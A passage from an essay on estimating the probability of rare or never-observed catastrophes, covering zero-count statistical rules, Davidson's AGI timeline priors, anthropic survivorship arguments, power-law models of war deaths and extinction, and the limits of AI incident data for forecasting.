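Laplace's estimate is about twice Jeffreys's because it adds twice as much imaginary data. Laplace's starting belief is equivalent to having already seen one trial with an event and one without, and Jeffreys's is equivalent to half of each. When the real count is zero, the imaginary events are the only ones in the numerator, so halving them roughly halves the estimate. With ten real events in the 81 years, the two methods would have given 13.3% and 12.8%.

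Statisticians call such starting beliefs "noninformative" because they hope the data will soon outweigh them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the label is misleading when the count is zero. A third commonly used belief produces an estimate of exactly zero. Laplace's and Jeffreys's both start with an even chance that p is above 50%, which for nuclear weapons would mean an even chance that somebody uses them in most years.

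Winkler and colleagues recommended starting from what people already know. In the contrast agent example, a doctor might expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's estimate falls to 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule of three's limit.

They also warned against using a high estimate to be on the safe side. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 negative results. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, so her chance of having it depended heavily on how often the test gives a false alarm. The rule of three put the upper limit at one in 4,300, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The best estimate after talking to medical experts was one in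 14,000, which implied a 5.3% chance, about three times as high.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining cautious estimates can give a more cautious result than intended. Suppose that an AI system causes harm only if two independent safeguards both fail, and that each has passed 100 tests without a failure. Multiplying the two 3% upper limits gives 0.09%. With Laplace's starting belief for each safeguard, however, the chance that the true probability of both failing is that high is under 1%, not the 5% a reader would expect.

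### What counts as a trial, and when counting starts

These formulas require a number of trials, but history isn't divided into trials. Suppose a new kind of AI system has been in use for one year without causing a certain kind of accident. If the year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an accident in the next year. If it counts as twelve monthly trials, the rule gives 12/25, or 48%. The estimate approaches 50% as the units get smaller, even though the evidence is the same.

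The choice of time unit matters little when the record is much longer than the forecast period. For nuclear use, switching from yearly to monthly trials raises the estimate for next year only from 1.20% to 1.22%. But the start date still matters. For an AI event that has never happened, counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, gives 70 years without the event, and Laplace's rule puts the probability for the next year at 1.4%. Counting from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, gives four years and a probability of 17%.

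Both start dates are defensible, and the choice between them can't be made by arithmetic alone. Starting in 1956 assumes that the programs of the 1960s were as likely to produce the event as the systems of the 2020s. Someone who thinks they were not can start in 2022, but this discards 66 years of evidence.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to correct Laplace's rule for forecasts of AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what someone should believe about the arrival of AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

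Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, based on 64 years of failure up to 2020. But it also implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure would be 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so a rule that starts at 50% still gives too high an estimate after 64 failures.

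Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability", the chance of success that a sensible person would have given to the first trial. If that chance is 1/N, the simplest version of his model gives

P(AGI in the next m years) = m/(N + n + m − 1)

after n years without it. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. He chose N by looking at how long other ambitious projects had taken, which raises the problem of choosing among classes of past events that a later section covers. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value. After 64 years, that gives 16/379, or 4.2%, by 2036.

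The new formula is much less sensitive to the start date. With N at 300, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year is 0.27% if the years are counted from 1956 and 0.33% if they are counted from late 2022. The estimates are close because seventy years without AGI lower the starting figure of 0.33% by only about a fifth. The choice of N therefore largely determines the answer.

Research effort has grown much faster than the number of years elapsed, so Davidson also used other definitions of a trial. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI. In another, it is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single system. A tenfold increase in computation then amounts to about 231 trials, whether it takes ten years or one. His estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were as follows:

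| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with the clock starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He then averaged several versions, giving some weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition.

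His cautious scenario assumed that the most expensive training run would still cost only $100 million in 2036, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. In the computation version, trials have therefore accumulated much faster than the cautious scenario assumed.

The calendar version has a worse problem because it ignores how much AI systems have improved. Rerunning it at the end of 2026 lowers the chance of AGI in the following year from one in 364 to one in 370, because six more years have passed without AGI. Davidson listed this among the weaknesses of his framework, which leaves out evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. In 2021 he thought the omission made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. That reason gets weaker as AI systems advance. He offered the figures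 as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, which should now count for more than the figures do.

### The vote that never decided an election

When the event itself has never happened, its ingredients may still be common. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, used this to estimate the chance that one person's vote would decide a US presidential election. Candidates win by collecting electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. A single vote is therefore decisive only if the voter's state is otherwise tied and the national result depends on that state:

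P(decisive) = P(state tied) × P(state decides the election, given that it is tied)

Forecasters can estimate the first factor, the chance that a state ties, without having seen a tie. Their models, fitted to state results since 1948, predict each candidate's share of the vote with a margin of error. Suppose a model forecasts 51% for the Democrat in a state with two million voters, with a standard error of five percentage points. The probability is spread smoothly over hundreds of thousands of possible results, so the chance of an exact tie is about one in 256,000. If a tied state of that size would decide the election 2% of the time, the chance of a decisive vote is about one in 13 million.

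For 1992, Gelman and colleagues put the typical figure at about one in 10 million. It was one in 3.5 million in Vermont, and much lower in Utah, because a tie in such a Republican state would mean the Democrats were winning easily almost everywhere else. The second factor captures this only because the model allows for errors that affect the whole country or a whole region, instead of treating the states as independent.

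The count of zero is almost useless by comparison. After about 50 elections, Laplace's rule gives a 2% chance that the next one will be decided by a single vote. If a voter in each of the 50 states has about a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote, the chance that any state is both tied and decisive is roughly one in 200,000, so Laplace's figure is about 4,000 times too high.

Theory without data can err even further in the other direction. Many earlier researchers treated votes as independent coin tosses. Under that assumption, if each of two million voters had a 51% chance of choosing the Democrat, the probability of a tie would be a decimal point followed by more than 170 zeros. The assumption is wrong because the uncertainty in an election comes mostly from changes in opinion that affect many voters together.

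Gelman and colleagues checked their answer against near misses. Of 20,597 elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, candidates won 585 by fewer than 1,000 votes, 293 by fewer than 500 and 49 by fewer than 100. These numbers fall roughly in proportion to the margin, so a tie seems to fit the same pattern. For presidential elections, a similar rough count gave a probability of one in 25 million for a medium-sized state, which agreed with the model's average over all years.

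The election method works poorly for nuclear war. There were twenty crises in the 56 years from 1946 to 2001, or about 0.36 a year, and Laplace's rule gives a 4.5% chance of nuclear use in the next crisis. Multiplying the two gives 1.6% a year, while applying the rule directly to the 56 years gives 1.7%. Splitting the problem adds almost nothing because the second step also has a count of zero, whereas the election estimate had data for both steps. Using the method for an AI catastrophe requires checking whether each step has data, and whether one cause, such as a flaw shared by many copies of a model, could make several steps happen together.

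### Histories that nobody could observe

Counting years without human extinction is open to a special objection. If extinction had happened, nobody would be here to count, so every observer finds a record without extinction, however dangerous the world is. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that historical records therefore make such risks look smaller than they are.

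Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. Among 1,000 planets like ours, eruptions would occur on 500, and humanity would survive on 50 of those. Observers would then exist on 550 planets, but observers on only 50 of those planets, or 9%, would find an eruption in their past. The true rate of 50% is 5.5 times as high. If an eruption always killed everyone, no observer would ever find one, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that historical estimates of such events deserve no confidence.

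Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but disagrees with the conclusion drawn from it. Survivors should expect to see a frequency of 9% if they already know that the rate is 50%, but real survivors know the record and want to infer the rate. A record of two eruptions in 22 periods is about 5,000 times more probable if the rate is 9% than if it is 50%. The chance of surviving two eruptions is one in 100 at either rate, so having survived them doesn't favour one rate over the other. Survivors should therefore take the frequency they observe as their estimate of the rate.

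If every eruption is fatal, humanity's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. If the chance of extinction were 50% a century, humanity would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten centuries. At 1% a century, it would have about a 90% chance. To show that it doesn't matter whose survival is at stake, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars. She could have discovered a dead planet, so nobody would object if she inferred from the Earth's long history that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history and the same facts about volcanoes. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about eruptions from that.

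The weakest point in this reply is the assumption that ordinary reasoning about chance still holds when the event changes how many observers there will be. Philosophers disagree about that, and Thomas expects it to remain controversial. I find his answer more convincing than the objection, which would also imply that a man who has survived 1,000 parachute jumps cannot conclude that his parachutes are fairly safe.

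The objection also applies only to extinction or something close to it. A nuclear attack on one city would leave billions of people alive to record it, so the 81 years without one are ordinary evidence. Most definitions of AI catastrophe also allow for survivors.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much survivorship bias could affect such estimates. From the fact that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, they concluded that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. They then assumed that humans needed time to develop the ability to study their own past. In the simplest version, where that ability could appear at any moment, the limits rose by less than a factor of two, however slowly it tended to appear. This is because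 survivors in a very dangerous world would usually have developed the ability early and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. The limits failed only if the ability needed a nearly fixed time to develop, almost as long as our species has existed, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought implausible.

### When the risk is changing

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues deliberately excluded nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers that our ancestors didn't face. We can infer a great deal about the risk from asteroids from two hundred thousand years without extinction, because asteroids strike at much the same rate as they always have, but we can infer nothing from it about the risk from a technology that is a few years old.

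A count of zero limits the total risk accumulated over the past, but limiting the risk in any single year requires an assumption about how that total was spread. If hᵢ is the event's rate in year i, the chance of no events in n years is e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ), which falls to 5% when the rates add up to 3. An 81-year record with no events is compatible with different assumptions about the rate. If it was constant, the limit for each year is 3/81, as in the rule of three. If it grew by 10% a year, most of the total falls in the last two decades, and the limit on the probability in the final year is about 24%. If it doubled every year, that limit is about 78%.

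One can at least argue that the risk from nuclear weapons has been steady, since weapons, governments and alliances changed fairly slowly for most of the period. AI systems have changed much faster. The absence of an AI catastrophe in 1990 is evidence about the software of 1990, and even last year's clean record comes from systems that developers have since replaced. To use the record, a forecaster has to estimate how quickly the danger is growing from other evidence, such as what the systems can do, how many people rely on them and how often smaller failures occur.

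## Can small disasters tell us about the largest ones?

When an enormous disaster has never happened, forecasters usually still have records of smaller ones. The Correlates of War Project counts 16.6 million soldiers killed in the Second World War, but fewer than 10,000 in more than half of the interstate wars on its list. If wars of every size follow the same pattern, the small ones are evidence about wars larger than any so far. Small AI failures might likewise be evidence about AI failures larger than any so far.

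### One curve for every war

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, collected figures on deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes two patterns that Richardson claimed to find in the wars of 1820 to 1945. New wars began at random, with the same chance every year. Their sizes followed a power law, in which the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α.

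Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data. Both patterns fitted about as well as one could expect if they were exactly true. For the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, he estimated α at 1.53, give or take 0.07. The chance that such a war kills at least x soldiers is then

P(X ≥ x) = (x / 7,061)^−0.53

Of 1,000 wars that kill more than 7,061 people, about 295 would kill more than 70,000, 87 more than 700,000, 26 more than 7 million and 8 more than 70 million.

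Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because a few extreme events account for much of the total. Clauset illustrates this with heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, about 60,000 would match the tallest man on record (2.72 metres), and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

An average means little when a single event can dominate it. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) put the average for the 38 interstate wars since 1946 at 93,334 battle deaths. One more war the size of the Second World War would raise it to about 517,000. By contrast, adding the tallest man on record to 38 men of ordinary height would raise their average height by less than 3 cm.

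Wars ten times larger are only 3.4 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about three times as many deaths to the total as the one before. The average therefore depends on where the curve stops, and more data would not settle it. If no war could be larger than the Second World War, the average war above the 7,061-death threshold would kill about 300,000 soldiers. If the curve continued to 8 billion deaths, the average would be about 5.6 million, and wars larger than any on record would account for about 95% of it.

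For the same reason, the largest event so far is a poor guide to the largest possible. Under this power law, a war that reaches the size of the Second World War has a 69% chance of reaching twice that size and a 30% chance of reaching ten times that size. A forecaster in 1938 who took the First World War as the worst that could happen would have greatly underestimated the Second. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) uses estimates of about 15 million deaths in the First World War, including civilians, and about 73 million in the Second.

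### Did war change after 1945?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence, including war, has declined over the long run. The great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War ended in 1953. Pinker measured war deaths as a share of world population and credited the decline to the spread of reason, liberal democracy and human rights.

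Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study extreme risks, objected that the quiet has been too short to prove anything. They collected data on 565 conflicts and mass killings that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60 AD to the war against the Islamic State. Those that killed at least five million were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is 52%. Cirillo repeated the point in *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods.

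Cirillo and Taleb's tail was so heavy that the average again had no finite value, although no war can kill more people than there are. To get round this, they replaced each death toll y with

z = L − H ln((H − y) / (H − L))

where H is the world's population and L is the smallest conflict they counted. This hardly changes ordinary wars, but it stretches the last part of the scale to infinity. With H at 7.2 billion, a toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million, while one of 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion. They fitted a curve to the new numbers and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the true average came out at about 37 million deaths, twice the average of the recorded conflicts.

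Many of the older death tolls are guesses. Historians estimate that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, but Cirillo and Taleb say the real figure could be a tenth of that. Their results barely changed when they dropped conflicts at random or varied the estimates, but these checks would not reveal whether most ancient death tolls are wrong in the same direction.

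Clauset first published his own test in 2018. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which a quarter of the 95 wars did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated histories in which the probability that a war would be large never changed. Each simulation kept the real starting dates and gave every war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. Of these histories, 62% had a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

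He then extended the simulations and the postwar trend into the future. Large wars would have to stay as rare as they were from 1940 to 2003 for about another 100 years before the long peace stood out from 95% of the simulated histories. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would stand out only a few decades sooner.

The 62% makes the no-change view look stronger than it is, because it allows the quiet stretch to fall anywhere in the 181 years. People who believe in the long peace have reasons to look at 1945 in particular, such as nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations. If 24 large wars came at a constant rate over the whole period, a 64-year stretch chosen in advance would contain 8.5 on average, with about a 15% chance of five or fewer. This is weak evidence of a change.

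In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a conclusion close to Clauset's. According to Williams's *Is War Less Deadly?*, Braumoeller used a test designed for power laws and found no good evidence that wars had become less deadly, whether he counted total deaths or divided them by the population of the world or of the countries at war. Williams repeated the comparison on newer data with ordinary statistical methods and found no trend in total deaths per war, but a decline in deaths relative to population.

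Much of the later argument is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that a decline in raw battle deaths looks unlikely for any turning point between 1856 and 1989, but that a decline in deaths adjusted for population is probable for a broad range of war sizes. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that a war in Yemen would grow if Canada had more people, and that population has grown so fast that the division nearly always produces a decline. Deaths per person are the right measure of an individual's risk of dying in war, but a fall in that rate caused by births in countries that were not fighting is not evidence about how far a war could spread.

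Other researchers have looked for turning points directly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods suited to heavy tails and found changes around 1910 and 1950, and also around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) finds that the most likely single change was in 1950, though 1939 and 1965 are also plausible. HumanProgress' *A new entry in the decline of war debate* presents a reply to Clauset in which Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel also conclude that war has declined. *Wars are becoming less frequent* (Gleditsch and Pickering, 2014) counted wars instead of deaths and found that interstate wars had reached a record low after the Cold War, with none from 2004 to 2010. Interstate war has since returned, with the most deaths in Ukraine.

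I think these results make a change around 1950 more likely than not. They are less reassuring about the future, because a process that has changed four times in two centuries can change again.

The dispute is about stationarity, the assumption that the underlying risk of war stays constant over time. Clauset and Braumoeller start from this assumption and look for strong evidence against it, but large wars are so rare that strong evidence either way would take a century to collect. Failing to find a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, and Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Constant risk and a lasting peace are not the only possibilities. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* finds that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law, which would make long quiet periods more common than a constant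 rate implies.

### From the Second World War to extinction

Stephen Clare, who studies the risk of war between great powers, put the chance of a war that causes human extinction before 2100 at about 1%, or 0.0124% a year. Vasco Grilo (2023) estimated about 6 in 100 trillion a year in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Clare's annual figure is roughly two billion times as high.

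Clare started with Braumoeller's power law, which gives each war a 0.03% chance of reaching 8 billion battle deaths. Clauset's curve gives nearly the same result, because it puts the chance at 0.06% for wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths, and about half of all wars are that large. Clare then doubled Braumoeller's figure to 0.06% to account for civilian deaths. If a new war starts every two years, there will be 38 or 39 by 2100, and the chance that one of them kills everyone is 2.3%.

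He also considered the possibility that the risk had fallen since 1945, with a fifth as many wars and half the chance of extreme escalation. That gave a forecast of 0.23%. Before looking at the record, he thought it 65% likely that the risk had stayed constant. But if great-power wars had a 2% chance of starting each year, as in earlier centuries, the chance of none in 77 years was 21%, against 73% if the annual chance had fallen by four fifths. He therefore lowered his probability of constant risk to 35%, and the weighted average of the two forecasts came to 0.95%.

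| | Clare | Grilo |
|---|---|---|
| What is counted | Battle deaths in each war | Combatant deaths in each year, as a share of world population |
| Curve | One power law | 111 types, fitted to the worst 10% of years from 1816 to 2014 |
| How estimates are combined | Average of constant and reduced risk, weighted by plausibility | Median of the 100 curves that fit best |
| Civilian deaths | Double the chance of extinction | Equal to combatant deaths |
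| Annual chance of extinction | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 16 trillion |

Most of these differences have little effect on the estimate. When Grilo fitted a power law to his own data, he got 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. Their final estimates differ because Grilo also fitted other curves and took the median.

*War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) found a power law plausible for war sizes but couldn't reject a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls much faster. The worst 10% of years in Grilo's data is about 20 years, 12 of them from the two world wars. In the worst year, combat killed 0.15% of the world's population. Many different curves can fit 20 points and still give very different probabilities for a war that kills everyone.

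The median is harder to defend. If nobody knows which curve is right, the rules of probability call for a weighted average:

P(extinction) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

where Pᵢ is the probability that curve i gives and wᵢ is how plausible that curve is. If the power law deserves a weight of only 1%, the total is at least 0.000122% a year even if every other curve gives zero. That is 19 million times Grilo's figure. The median gives almost no weight to this possibility because most of the curves are on the other side.

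Grilo avoided the mean out of a fair worry that a few extreme curves dominate it. Some of the well-fitting curves gave yearly extinction chances as high as 15.7%, and the simple mean of the 100 estimates is above 0.1%, about ten times Clare's figure. But at 15.7% a year, humanity would almost certainly not have survived the 199 years in the data, so that curve should get almost no weight, however well it fits the worst 20.

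Grilo also used extreme value theory, the mathematics of very large observations, under which the tail should follow a generalised Pareto curve. His best fit of that kind gave an extinction risk of exactly zero, because the curve ended before it reached 100% of the population. But Grilo acknowledges that he fitted the curve to the logarithms of the death tolls, whereas the theory applies to the tolls themselves. The theory is also exact only for infinitely many observations. When Grilo showed Clauset the work, Clauset replied that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

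Neither estimate deserves much trust. Clare's extends a straight line far past the last data point, and Grilo's combines curves that aren't based on any theory of war. Both use a 199-year record, and 129 of those years came before nuclear weapons.

### How a war becomes large

We can't tell which curve is right from the sizes of wars alone, so it helps to know how wars reach those sizes. Clauset and colleagues studied conflicts from 1946 to 2008, dividing each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. In any given year a conflict had about a 10% chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of growing tenfold or more. Reductions of the same size were about as likely. Their simulations matched the real sizes of wars when wars could escalate, but not when each war kept its first-year intensity until the end.

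Once civil wars kill more than about 500 people a year, they tend to shrink, perhaps because rebels run short of recruits and money. Very large civil wars are therefore rarer than Richardson's law would predict. Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in interstate wars, where governments can tax, conscript and bring in allies. Someone who had seen only small conflicts could not have predicted the tendency from their sizes, because it appears only in larger civil wars.

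The evidence on interstate wars is limited. Only 18 in the data lasted more than a year, and the simulations matched the largest wars best when the researchers set the starting death tolls 20 times higher and let the wars escalate twice as fast. Even so, the evidence on escalation is a better reason to believe in a heavy tail than the shape of a curve, because it shows what would have to continue for a war to become larger than any before it. To cause extinction, a war would have to keep escalating after it had killed most of the people fighting it.

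### Catastrophes of every kind

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used a wider set of disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combining lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event per year. All were wars, famines or epidemics, and many had several causes, as when famine left people too weak to survive disease.

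Among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, he found that those killing ten times the share were about ten times rarer. That implies a 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that kills 10%, or about 5% over 25 years. By comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a 2% chance that AI alone would kill that many people by 2050.

The pattern fails when extended down to smaller disasters. It predicts that events killing 0.1% of humanity should happen in 20% of years, but the recorded rate is 8%. Missing records may explain part of the shortfall. Extending the pattern up to events that kill everyone would give 0.02% a year, which is close to Clare's figure for war. However, this extrapolation to the largest events has no more evidence behind it than Clare's does.

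Steinhardt's rates are a useful check on forecasts that stray far from them. He argues that a new technology does not raise the risk much just by being new, since none so far has directly caused a disaster on this scale. A forecaster who gives a higher number should be able to name what the technology has in common with past causes of such disasters. For AI, he names the ability to copy itself and adapt, as a pathogen does, and to coordinate, as armies do.

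### Do AI incidents have a usable tail?

To apply Richardson's method to AI, a researcher would need a list of incidents with their sizes in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars. The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closest. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a version with 1,498 incidents, of which 567 involved malicious users and 314 involved failures or limitations of the AI systems. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, which cover different harms and both direct and indirect effects. But a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a rating of 2, so researchers can't fit a power law to the ratings directly.

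Serious cases are also very rare. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of its autonomous-vehicle incidents negligible or minor and only three "substantial". One of the three involved the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The number of incidents had levelled off, but a weighted total in which each substantial incident counted as ten showed weak signs of rising.

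The margin of error on a power law's exponent is roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of events in the tail. For Clauset's 51 wars that is 0.07. With three events and the same exponent it would be 0.31. The estimated chance that an event in the tail is at least 1,000 times larger than the smallest one there would range from 1.5% to 4.3% with 51 events and from 0.3% to 21% with three, before allowing for doubt about the shape of the curve. Jones and colleagues could extrapolate the probability of a harmful answer because they could generate as many test queries as they needed, which researchers can't do with accidents.

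Insurers need the same information and don't have it either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents per use of AI seem to be falling while the largest losses rise, from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits. It warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. That would undermine insurance, which relies on total losses becoming more predictable as insurers sell more policies. If the losses were as heavy-tailed as war deaths, doubling the number of policies would double the premiums but multiply the typical total loss by about 3.7.

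*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes a way to price such insurance, and uses more than 10,000 public cyber incidents to check that the method covers the main kinds of loss. It does not estimate how often AI agents will cause claims, and its severity scale has been compared only with losses in neighbouring fields, such as software outages. This is a sensible way to begin, but any tail an insurer assumes for losses from AI agents still comes from data on other kinds of loss.

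Better records would still not be enough if the largest events have a different cause from the smaller ones. Clauset and Gleditsch point out in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* that Richardson's pattern implies no statistical difference in kind between catastrophic wars and ordinary ones. That is believable for war because a small war can escalate into a large one, whereas a car crash can't grow into an event that kills a million people.

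Suppose AI causes 1,000 accidents a year that kill one person each, and each year there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody uses AI to make a weapon that kills a million. Each danger kills an average of 1,000 people a year. After ten years, a list of these events would contain 10,000 accidents and, with 99% probability, no weapon attacks. A researcher could fit a model to the accidents very precisely and learn nothing about the weapon attacks, which account for half of the expected deaths.

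The most useful incidents for a forecaster are therefore the ones that could have grown, such as a fault that spreads between systems or an attack that copies itself. Investigators should record how the harm from these incidents changed from hour to hour and what stopped it. An incident is evidence of a natural limit if it ended because it ran out of vulnerable computers, but not if it ended because an engineer happened to notice it.

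## Which past events should AI be compared with?

Richardson could fit one curve to small and large wars because everyone agreed that a future war would belong in the same category as past ones. Forecasters disagree about what kind of event an AI catastrophe would be. They have compared it with nuclear weapons, the spread of humans among other animals, and faulty cars, and each comparison yields a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and were debating it long before anyone tried to forecast AI.

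### An Englishman in Madeira

The English logician John Venn, whose *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, described an Englishman called John Smith who has consumption and is thinking of moving to Madeira. In his example, living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten consumptives. Both statistics can be true and both apply to Smith, but one gives him a 90% chance of harm and the other a 90% chance of benefit.

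In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". For Smith, that means consumptive Englishmen, if records of them exist. If they don't, the rule doesn't help us choose between Englishmen and consumptives, because neither class contains the other. The rule also doesn't specify how many cases make a statistic reliable.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other interpretations of probability face this problem as well as the frequency interpretation. Many philosophers had thought that only the frequency interpretation did, since a frequency has to be counted within a class. If a probability is a physical tendency, we have to specify which set-up has the tendency. If it is the support that evidence gives a claim, we have to specify which evidence. If it is a degree of belief,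 we can avoid the problem by requiring only that beliefs be consistent, but then the theory gives Smith no guidance on whether to sail.

Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith's chance of harm is 90% given that he is English and at most 10% given that he is consumptive, and there is no unconditional probability that he will be harmed. This removes the contradiction, but Hájek concedes that Smith still has to decide which number to act on.

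War forecasters also have to choose which past events to use for comparison. *Book Review* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post about *Superforecasting* by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, considers the chance that North and South Korea will fight a war in the next ten years that kills more than 1,000 people. A poor forecaster might say 90% because North Korea seems crazy. A good one might start with the roughly 50 years since the Koreas last fought, which suggests a chance of no more than about 20% per decade, and adjust from there.

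The gap was in fact about 62 years by then, and Laplace's rule turns 62 years of peace into a 14% chance of war in the next ten. But if we count from 1948, when both states came into being, the record includes the war that began in 1950, and the same rule gives 24%. We could also use all pairs of states since the Second World War. In King and Zeng's data, these pairs were at war in 0.34% of the years recorded, or about 3% per decade. The highest estimate is about seven times the lowest, and they differ only in which years and countries they include.

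### The outside view

Starting from a class of past cases is often called the outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Dan Lovallo. A planner who takes this view looks up how similar projects turned out, instead of taking the inside view and estimating how long each step of the project will take.

Kahneman's favourite example came from his own experience. In Israel in the 1970s, he was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making, and everyone on it expected to finish within about two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given a similar estimate, how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

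Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger dataset. They reported in 2002 that about nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast, with railways running over by an average of 45%. If planners nearly always err in the same direction, adding the average past overrun to the next estimate will improve most forecasts. This works because the next railway will have much in common with earlier ones, including planners who want approval and contractors who want the job.

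The evidence is thinner for political events. Tetlock ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) said that about an hour of training, which included how to use comparison classes, improved probability judgements by about 10% over a year. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the training also covered probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid biases, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the improvement came from comparison classes.

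Tetlock and Gardner believe that the method also works for events that look unique, because they see uniqueness as a matter of degree. In 2015 a new left-wing government in Greece was in a standoff with its creditors, and investors wanted to know whether the country would leave the euro. Dawn's *Forecasts about Greek eurozone exit* points out that no country had ever left and that Greece could presumably leave only once, so there would never be a track record. A forecaster could still ask how often governments that promised to defy their lenders ended up signing a deal, or how often countries have left a currency union, as the Czechs and Slovaks did within weeks of splitting Czechoslovakia in 1993. Greece signed a new loan agreement that summer and kept the euro. A single outcome can't show which reference class was best, but either would have been a better starting point than the fact that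 no country had ever left the euro.

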